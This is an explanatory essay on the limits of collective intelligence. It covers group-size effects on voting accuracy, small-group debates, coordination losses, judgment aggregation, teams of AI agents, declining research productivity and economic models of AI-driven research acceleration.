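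Suppose both cues are right 60% of the time, and each animal follows the independent cue with a probability of 75% and the shared cue with a probability of 25%. In a very large group, 45% of the animals follow the independent cue to the right answer and 30% follow it to the wrong one. The other 25% all vote the same way, so the right option gets 70% of the votes when the shared cue is right and 45% when it is wrong. The animals that follow the shared cue therefore decide every vote, and the group is right only 60% of the time, as often as the shared cue.

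| Group size | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 21 | 71% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 60% |

A group of 21 is best in this case. In a small group, more than half the animals sometimes follow the independent cue to the right answer by chance, and then the group is right whatever the shared cue suggests. This happens less often in larger groups. Kao and Couzin show that accuracy is guaranteed to approach 100% as groups grow only if pr > 1/2, where p is the probability of following the independent cue and r is how often that cue is right. This was true in only a minority of the environments they modelled.

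But the majority rule sets this limit, because a large group has all the information it needs. Someone who knew the proportions in the example could tell from the vote count which option was right, since a winner with about 70% of the votes is right and a winner with about 55% is wrong. More generally, extra members can't lower the best accuracy a group could achieve, because a perfect method of combining votes could ignore them. Animals probably can't make such calculations, but people sometimes can.

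Dividing a large group may also help. According to *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, a group behaves like a smaller one if its subgroups each decide before the whole group does. This loses information, which makes decisions less accurate when members are independent. Nine people who are each right 60% of the time are right together 73% of the time if they vote directly, but 72% if three groups of three vote first. When a shared cue would mislead a large group, losing information can make the decision more accurate.

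A mixture of easy questions and hard ones, which most members get wrong, can also favour a moderate group size. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* (2015), Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos used simulations and mathematics to study committees that can't predict whether the next question will be easy or hard. Their 2018 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), gives elections with surprising results as examples of hard questions.

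Suppose a group decides by majority vote, and 60% of the questions are easy and the rest are hard. Each member is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones. Overall, one person is right 64% of the time, a group of seven is right 70% of the time, and a group of 101 is right 61% of the time. Seven people already get 97% of the easy questions right, so adding members helps little there, but it keeps making the group worse at the hard ones. The Santa Fe Institute reports that groups of about five to seven often did best in the research.

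The result depends on how difficult the questions are. If members are right 60% of the time on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, one person is right 44% of the time, seven people do no better, and a huge crowd is right 60% of the time. So five to seven isn't a general rule. Many real committees are not much larger, though. The Santa Fe Institute's slides list juries of 6 to 15 people in most countries and central bank boards of 5 to 12. Cost and the difficulty of holding a discussion could explain these sizes just as well.

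### Four small debates against a large crowd

Discussion makes people's opinions more alike, which might make a crowd's average less accurate. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 5,180 people at a public event. Each person first answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. People then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

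As expected, the average of all 5,180 first answers had 52% less error than a typical individual's answer. But among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of just four group answers had 49% less error than the average of the 1,400 members' first answers.

Averaging the large crowd's answers had already cancelled out nearly all of the unrelated errors, so most of the remaining error was bias, which discussion reduced. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed more to their decisions than averaging their estimates or following the most confident person. Answering a second time doesn't explain the improvement, because second answers to questions the groups had not discussed reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%.

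Navajas and colleagues also found that members of the same group gave more similar answers after talking, while the groups' averages moved further apart. Averaging one answer from each of several groups was therefore more accurate than averaging several answers from the same group. The average of five revised answers from five different groups was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers. A crowd that talks in many small, separate groups can benefit from discussion without everyone making similar errors.

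Groups in the experiment discussed only four questions, all about facts that a member might know or be able to work out. Discussion may help less with questions about the future, where nobody knows the answer and everybody has read the same news. We also can't tell from the experiment how many debates would be best for other questions.

### Lost effort and poor coordination

People who work on a task together face problems that voters don't. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner described a group's actual output as its potential output minus the losses from working together. He attributed those losses to reduced motivation and poor coordination.

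Bibb Latané and colleagues separated the effects of reduced effort and poor coordination in 1979 by asking students to shout as loudly as they could. Students who shouted alone but believed five others were shouting with them made 74% as much noise as when they knew they were alone. They had nobody to coordinate with, so that drop came from reduced effort. In real groups of six, each person contributed only 36% of what they produced alone. The further drop came from coordination problems, such as shouting at slightly different times.

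Coordination quickly gets harder as a group grows, because the number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 10 in a group of five to 496 in a group of 32. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* compared 47 teams of 1 to 32 people who mapped reports from a crisis. People in teams put in less effort than people working independently, but they collaborated more as the teams grew. The largest teams did better than the same number of people working separately, so the benefits of collaboration outweighed the lost effort.

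Whether extra members help also depends on how the task combines their work. Steiner distinguished tasks in which one success is enough from tasks in which everyone has to succeed. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a riddle, the chance that at least one member solves it is 83% in a group of five and 97% in a group of ten. But if each person has to complete one part of a job and has a 90% chance of doing it correctly, a group of five succeeds 59% of the time and a group of ten only 35% of the time.

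These figures show a group's potential, and real groups can fall below it. For example, someone may solve the riddle but fail to convince the others. *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* describes research in which free discussion hindered good decisions when time was short or one person led the group.

### Do groups have a general ability?

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a general factor of intelligence in groups, like the g that many psychologists find in individuals. They put 699 people in groups of two to five and gave them tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in their scores. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence, or c. A group's c also predicted how well it did on a later, more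 complex task, such as playing checkers against a computer.

A group's collective intelligence, c, was only weakly related to the average intelligence of its members or the intelligence of its smartest member. It was higher when members were better at reading emotions from people's eyes, when no one dominated the conversation, and when the group had more women. If this is right, people could form much more capable groups without becoming more intelligent.

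Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got very different results in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither taking turns nor the number of women made groups more capable. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. They suggested that some groups may have put less effort into every task, which would make scores on different tasks look related.

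In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did. The critics had much less data, so the case for some common factor is fairly strong. It is less certain how much of that factor comes from the members' own intelligence, partly because the 2021 team included researchers who had first proposed c. A factor that ranks small groups also doesn't show how well the best possible group could do.

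### When a group beats its best member

Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) tested whether a group can outperform its most capable member working alone. Participants assigned imaginary students to rooms, trying to satisfy each student's preferences while obeying rules such as keeping two students apart. The researchers could make the task more complex by adding students, rooms and rules without changing anything else. They first tested 1,200 people individually, then randomly assigned them to solve similar problems in groups or alone.

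On complex problems, but not on simple ones, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. Efficiency was measured as the quality of the solution relative to the time taken. Coordination takes time on every problem, but only the complex ones had enough possible solutions for several people to explore usefully.

The groups produced solutions faster than the highest-scoring individuals and tried a wider range of them, but those individuals still found better solutions. A group may therefore save time without solving anything its best member couldn't solve alone.

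### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent court

Groups can also hold inconsistent views even when each member's views are consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
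|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma, and it can also arise over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against the cuts to other spending that those two decisions require.

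List and Pettit proved that majority voting isn't the only rule with this problem. They looked for a rule that meets three conditions:

1. It works for any combination of consistent individual views.
2. It treats all members equally.
3. It treats all propositions equally, so the group's view of each depends only on who accepts it, in the same way for every proposition.

They proved that no such rule can guarantee group judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. Judgments are "complete" if, for each proposition, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation.

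The table proves this for three judges. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that these two claims are not both true. The second and third conditions require the court to treat the three propositions alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it rejects the proposition that the two claims are not both true, so completeness forces it to accept that both are true. It then has to accept that there was a contract, which it has already rejected.

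Groups can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its requirements. They can let one person decide, which treats members unequally. They can vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, which treats propositions unequally. They can also require a large majority, which can leave some questions undecided. With k propositions, guaranteeing consistency requires more than (k − 1)/k of the votes on each. The court votes on three propositions, so all three judges would have to agree. A group of 101 people deciding ten connected questions would need at least 91 votes on each.

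Sometimes the members' views make all of this unnecessary. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority's views then match those of the person in the middle, and they are consistent because that person's are.

The choice of method also affects accuracy. Suppose each of the three judges has an independent 80% chance of being right about each premise. If both premises are true, the defendant is liable, and voting on the premises gives the right verdict 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting on the conclusion. But if only one premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly finds the defendant liable 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the conclusion. The theorem shows that a group can't always follow its members on every question and still reason consistently,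 but it doesn't limit how often the group can be right.

### Teams of AI agents

If adding members to a team of AI agents kept improving it, people could build something like Bostrom's collective superintelligence from existing systems. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search and responding to what it finds. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 180 combinations of model, team structure and test, later extended to 260 across six tests.

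They used four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work separately and a program joins their results without comparing them. In centralised teams, one agent divides up the work and checks it. In decentralised teams, the agents debate with one another. Hybrid teams have a coordinator but also let agents talk directly. The table shows average scores for models released by 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

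| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% |
| Computer tasks using typed commands | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% |

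Across all the tests, using a team lowered the score by an average of 0.3%, but the effect varied widely. In financial analysis, the best teams scored 81% higher than a single agent. This work divides naturally into parts. One agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings.

In Minecraft, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, arranging the blocks and crafting the wall. Each step depended on the one before, and one agent could see everything it needed. A team divided this work among different agents, which spent much of their effort on messages.

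Simple arithmetic shows why the structure of the task matters so much. If five agents answer the same yes-or-no question independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. If ten agents work in a chain and each passes its part on correctly 95% of the time, the chain succeeds only 60% of the time. Checking can prevent some of these failures. Independent teams, which had no checking, did worst on most of the tests.

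### Whether strong agents gain less from teamwork

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. A strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct, while coordination takes as much work as before. Part of the shrinking benefit comes from the scoring scale, which stops at 100%, so a score of 63% can rise by at most 59% in relative terms, while a score of 35% can almost triple. But this limit can't explain why some teams did worse than a single agent.

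The 45% figure is a rough guide. Teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 63%, and hardly any better on tasks with typed commands, where it scored 34%. The rule fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test that Kim and colleagues checked in the two tests they added later. But the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in scores on combinations it wasn't fitted to. The term that produces the threshold also becomes unreliable under a stricter check that accounts for there being only six tests.

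Each team also had to share about as many tokens as a single agent used, an average of 4,800 per attempt. This fairly tests whether a fixed number of tokens is better used by one agent or split among several. It doesn't show what a team could do if every new member brought its own token budget, as a new employee does.

As a team grows, messages take up a larger share of a fixed budget. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns rises roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a large team more than triples the turns. They conclude that in teams of more than three or four, each agent has too little of the budget left for reasoning. But the best size depends on the model as well as the task. In their own tests of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its best decentralised score with fewer.

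### How gains level off as agents are added

In the earlier study *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian and colleagues (2024) connected more than a thousand agents in networks and had them improve one another's work. As the number of agents grew, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. Irregular networks did better than regular ones.

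The two studies used different kinds of tasks. Qian and colleagues' tests included multiple-choice questions and short programming problems, according to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). An agent can attempt these without exploring a changing environment, so several agents can compare answers and correct one another. Kim and colleagues chose tasks with many steps, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Adding agents can therefore improve results on the first kind of task and worsen them on the second.

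As with other AI benchmarks, the levelling off may come from the test itself, so it also doesn't prove that teams have reached a limit on ability. There is good reason to expect a real limit for teams made up of copies of one model, though, because agents that learned from the same data are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

Later studies don't agree on a best number either. In *Maestro* (2025), accuracy stopped improving beyond four agents and then fell slightly, because repeated answers made the system less likely to choose the right one. Three or four agents and two or three rounds of discussion gave the best balance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members. That figure reflects token use rather than quality, and total token use kept rising as the teams grew.

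Members also have to be capable enough to benefit from one another. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents built on the same model and concluded that effective teamwork requires a capable model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) supports this. Together with Kim and colleagues' threshold, these findings suggest that teamwork may help most when agents are good enough to recognise a better answer but not so good that they would usually find it alone.

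Combining different models might make their mistakes less alike, but a weaker model also makes more mistakes, and so far mixing models hasn't helped much. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web search test. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored 2 points higher.

Better communication could raise some of these limits. The agents in these experiments had to communicate in words, which uses tokens and loses detail. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might instead share their internal states directly. That would make coordination more efficient and give each agent more of the others' information. It wouldn't help with a task that one agent can finish in three steps, and it might make the agents' mistakes even more alike.

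## Science as a collective effort: whether discovery is slowing

Scientific research is a far larger collective effort than any committee or team of AI agents, with millions of people building on results published before they were born. If collective thinking has an upper limit, science is a natural place to look for signs of it. Economists have found that it takes more and more researchers to keep technology improving at the same rate. That makes progress more expensive, but it doesn't show that progress has to stop.

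### How much research an improvement takes

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. If such a worker earns $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 100 researchers, even if much of the money goes to equipment.

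Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. But the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by the same factor. The version Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 also gives a factor of more than 18. Other ways of counting the industry's research give falls of 8-fold to 26-fold.

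| Area | Measure of progress | Period | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Percentage growth in transistors | 1971–2014 | 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | Percentage growth in yield | 1969–2009 | 52-fold |
| Corn, including crop protection | Percentage growth in yield | 1969–2009 | 12-fold |
| Cotton, including crop protection | Percentage growth in yield | 1969–2009 | None (it rose by about two-thirds) |
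| New drugs | Number approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 5-fold |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 25-fold |
| All cancers | Years of life saved, per publication | 1975–2006 | 1.2-fold |
| Whole US economy | Percentage growth in productivity | 1930s–2000s | 41-fold |

Research productivity fell 41-fold across the whole economy, because research effort rose 23-fold while the growth rate fell by almost half. This decline can't be explained only by each technology running into diminishing returns while people keep inventing new ones, as electric power followed steam. In that case, research productivity would have fallen within each industry but not overall.

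Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each one in 2014 was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip as a researcher in 1971. By that measure, research became vastly more productive. The objection works less well for medicine, where Bloom and colleagues count new drugs and years of life instead of percentages and still find a fall in research productivity.

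The decline isn't universal or steady, either. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive. Some companies may also have moved towards research that protects their market position, which would lower measured productivity even if good ideas were no harder to find.

### Rising cost without a stop

Bloom and colleagues describe the pattern with a simple equation:

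growth rate of A = αA^(−β)S.

A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. For chips, β is only about 0.2, so each doubling of transistors requires about 15% more researchers to keep growth at the same rate. For the whole economy, β is about 3.4, so each doubling of productivity requires between ten and eleven times as many. For a given improvement in technology, ideas for better chips have therefore become harder to find by a smaller factor than most ideas have. Research productivity in the chip industry fell so far because chips improved so much.

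If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow but never end. With S fixed, the equation implies that A eventually grows without limit in proportion to t^(1/β), where t is time. With a β of 3.4 and growth that starts at 1.5% a year, productivity would double after about 190 years, compared with 46 years at a steady 1.5%. The next doubling would take almost 2,000 more years.

This differs from Chalmers's example, in which gains halve with each generation and so add up to a finite total. But the data can't show which description is right in the long run, because a curve that levels off far above today's technology could look the same so far.

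A shortage of researchers is a nearer problem. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate. If 1% of workers did research today and the workforce stayed the same size, every worker would have to be a researcher in about 86 years. According to ZME Science, Van Reenen, who co-wrote the study, thinks any hard limit on technology is still a long way off, provided that people keep putting more resources into research. Population growth and improvements in communication have helped with that so far, but neither can continue indefinitely.

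### Fewer ideas, longer training or too much to read

The simplest explanation is that people find the easy ideas first, which Works in Progress describes as picking the low-hanging fruit. If this is right, the remaining discoveries are harder in themselves, and any mind seeking them would face the same difficulty, though a more capable one might make them faster.

*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) proposes a different cause. Knowledge accumulates, but every person is born without any, so each generation has more to learn before it can add something new. People can respond by training longer or by specialising, and specialists need to work in teams. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor planned the first microprocessor but didn't know how to turn the plan into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the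 world who knew how.

Jones tested the idea with 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. Among inventors whose birth dates he could find, the age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.

Longer training alone can explain little of the fall in research productivity. If the starting age rose by 0.66 years per decade, inventors would have started less than three years later in 2014 than in 1971, a delay equal to about 8% of a career from age 29 to 65. Jones may have missed some of the delay, because he measured age only for people who first appeared in the records between 25 and 35. But most of any large effect would have to come from specialisation. His comparison of fields fits this, since drug patents averaged 2.91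 inventors and amusement device patents averaged 1.41, yet first-time inventors in nearly every field were about 29.

Jones shows that a growing burden of knowledge affects economic growth in much the same way as a shrinking supply of ideas, so we can't tell from growth figures which one is happening. The two have very different implications for an upper limit, because a limit caused by the burden of knowledge depends on how people learn and wouldn't apply to a mind that could copy what its predecessors knew.

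A third possibility is that good ideas exist and people could understand them, but nobody notices them. Johan Chu and James Evans looked for signs of this in 90 million papers in a 2021 study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*. According to an immunologist's commentary, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, they found that as research activity in a field grows, new papers have a harder time getting cited and established work becomes harder to challenge.

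The commentary also says that the number of papers in most disciplines has risen about 16-fold in fifty years. Someone who reads ten papers a week can read about half the output of a field that publishes 1,000 a year, but only 3% of one that publishes 16,000. That reader has to choose which papers to read, and those that are already widely cited are a safe choice.

Citation counts alone can't show that the neglected papers contained anything valuable. Genetics provides more direct evidence that promising work is neglected. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that researchers neglect even highly promising genes that they could study with existing technology. In genetics, at least, people haven't run out of things to discover. The reasons for the neglect may include which genes earlier work makes easy to study, how funders award grants,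 and what helps a young scientist's career.

Crowding could also explain part of Bloom and colleagues' result. They assume that twice as many researchers at any one time produce twice as many ideas. If the number of ideas rises only as the ¾ power of the number of researchers, because people duplicate one another's work, the 18-fold fall for chips becomes about 9-fold. The researchers would be losing some of their effort to poor coordination, as the shouting students did. A 9-fold fall is still large, so duplication is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

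### Whether discoveries have become less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. According to *Pandora's Box* (2023), they analysed 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents, then did the same with four more collections containing another 20 million papers.

They used the CD index, which measures whether later work cites a paper instead of the sources it built on. Its formula is

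CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R).

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If these numbers are 6, 2 and 2, the index is 0.4. A paper that completely replaces its sources scores 1, and one that people always cite together with its sources scores −1.

In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans used a measure of this kind to compare teams, and found that small teams tend to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tend to develop existing ideas. Large teams are still useful, since someone has to develop the ideas and some experiments need hundreds of people. But if every field moved towards large teams, researchers might open up fewer new directions even with plenty left to find.

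Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that the decline Park measured comes mainly from faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so the paper scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Suppose the true average is always 0.05, but the database lists no references for 30% of the cited papers from an early year and 5% of those from a later year. The measured average then falls from about 0.34 to 0.10, even though the science hasn't changed.

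Park's data contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software hid them from the charts, but they still counted in the averages. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents that scored 1 and were listed with no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. They also shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references the same, and got almost the same decline.

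When Holst and colleagues removed the papers that scored 1, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers. But they had no reference counts for the main collection, so they removed every paper with that score, including any that were truly disruptive. Their patent records were better, and a smaller decline remained for patents. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that papers also show a significant decline after the suspect records are removed.

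The criticism is strong enough to make the size of the original decline unreliable, and researchers still dispute whether a smaller decline is real. We could learn little about an upper limit even from an undisputed decline, because the index measures how people cite earlier work, not how much they discover. The dispute doesn't affect Bloom and colleagues' results, which don't use citations to measure progress.

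### Chollet and Yudkowsky on whether science could go faster

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet used the record of science to argue against an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving a brain alone achieves little. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had few opportunities to use that brilliance. In his view, civilisation as a whole is what solves hard problems, and it already improves itself by building better tools. Yet he thought science had made only linear progress despite growing effort, with physics advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He attributed this to bottlenecks, which appear in other parts of a system when one part improves.

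Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an intelligence explosion is possible, responded point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He agreed that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but said this doesn't show it needs much. Human players built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing itself. He also pointed out that chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and this didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable than them.

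The comparison with chimpanzees refutes the general argument that dependence on an environment keeps all minds at about the same level, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent than humans a mind could be. The Go example is a weaker guide to science, because a program that knows the rules can play millions of games entirely on a computer, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and the need to teach every new person from the beginning. He thought a single machine might have neither problem. The teaching problem is Jones's burden of knowledge, for which there is good evidence, but Yudkowsky gave little evidence that bureaucracies were to blame. He also rejected Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially, citing the growth of the world economy.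 Bloom and colleagues' figures support him on the growth, but they also show that research effort had to grow exponentially to sustain it.

Much of their disagreement depends on how much of research is thinking. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold. If experiments take a share w of the time and don't get faster, the speed-up is

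1/(w + (1 − w)/1,000).

For the speed-up to equal 50, experiments must take only about 2% of the time. If experiments take half the time, the speed-up is just under two, however fast the researchers think. Researchers could choose quicker experiments, as Yudkowsky expected, but in many sciences they need the slow ones to answer the question.

### Whether AI changes the constraint

AI could relax several of these limits. A new copy of a trained model doesn't have to spend 29 years learning, and developers can make as many copies as their hardware allows. A model can also read far more papers than a person can. If AI systems did the research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than the human population.

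Mathematics should show the effect early, because it needs few physical experiments. AI scores on FrontierMath's research-level problems rose very quickly, but people chose those problems and knew how to check the answers. Research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking. Software can check proofs written in a formal language, but mathematicians would still have to decide which correct theorems to read, so many new proofs could make the shortage of attention worse.

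Companies are using more AI in their research. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The chart doesn't measure research output. By Bloom and colleagues' method, if a researcher otherwise costs $2,000 a day, an extra $600 of AI adds 30% to research effort. Research productivity then falls unless progress speeds up by at least 30%.

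AI research could sustain its own acceleration only if better AI increased research effort faster than research got harder. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, research gets harder in proportion to A^β. If AI does the research, and better AI raises the effective number of researchers in proportion to A^φ, the growth rate is proportional to A^(φ − β). Progress then accelerates if φ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. With a β of 0.2, as for chips, a modest benefit from better AI would be enough for acceleration. With a β of 3.4, each doubling of A would have to multiply research effort more than tenfold.

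Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this kind of feedback in more detail. Their rough calculation suggests the feedback isn't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. They also consider the possibility that AI systems improve on AI research benchmarks but not at other valuable work. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of these researchers call the estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better algorithms. They think shortages of data, computing power or experiments might end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

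Other forecasts differ mainly in what they assume about such bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation assumes this level of automation rather than predicting it. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* forecasts progress that looks more linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds repetition and waste.

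Faster progress wouldn't prove that ideas had become easier to find. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, improvements can come faster even when each takes more work than the last, if the amount of work done per year grows fast enough. Suppose the first advance takes one unit of work, the second two, the third three and so on, while AI quadruples the amount of work done every year. The number of advances per year would then roughly double each year. Once the supply of chips, electricity or experiments stopped growing, advances would come more and more slowly.
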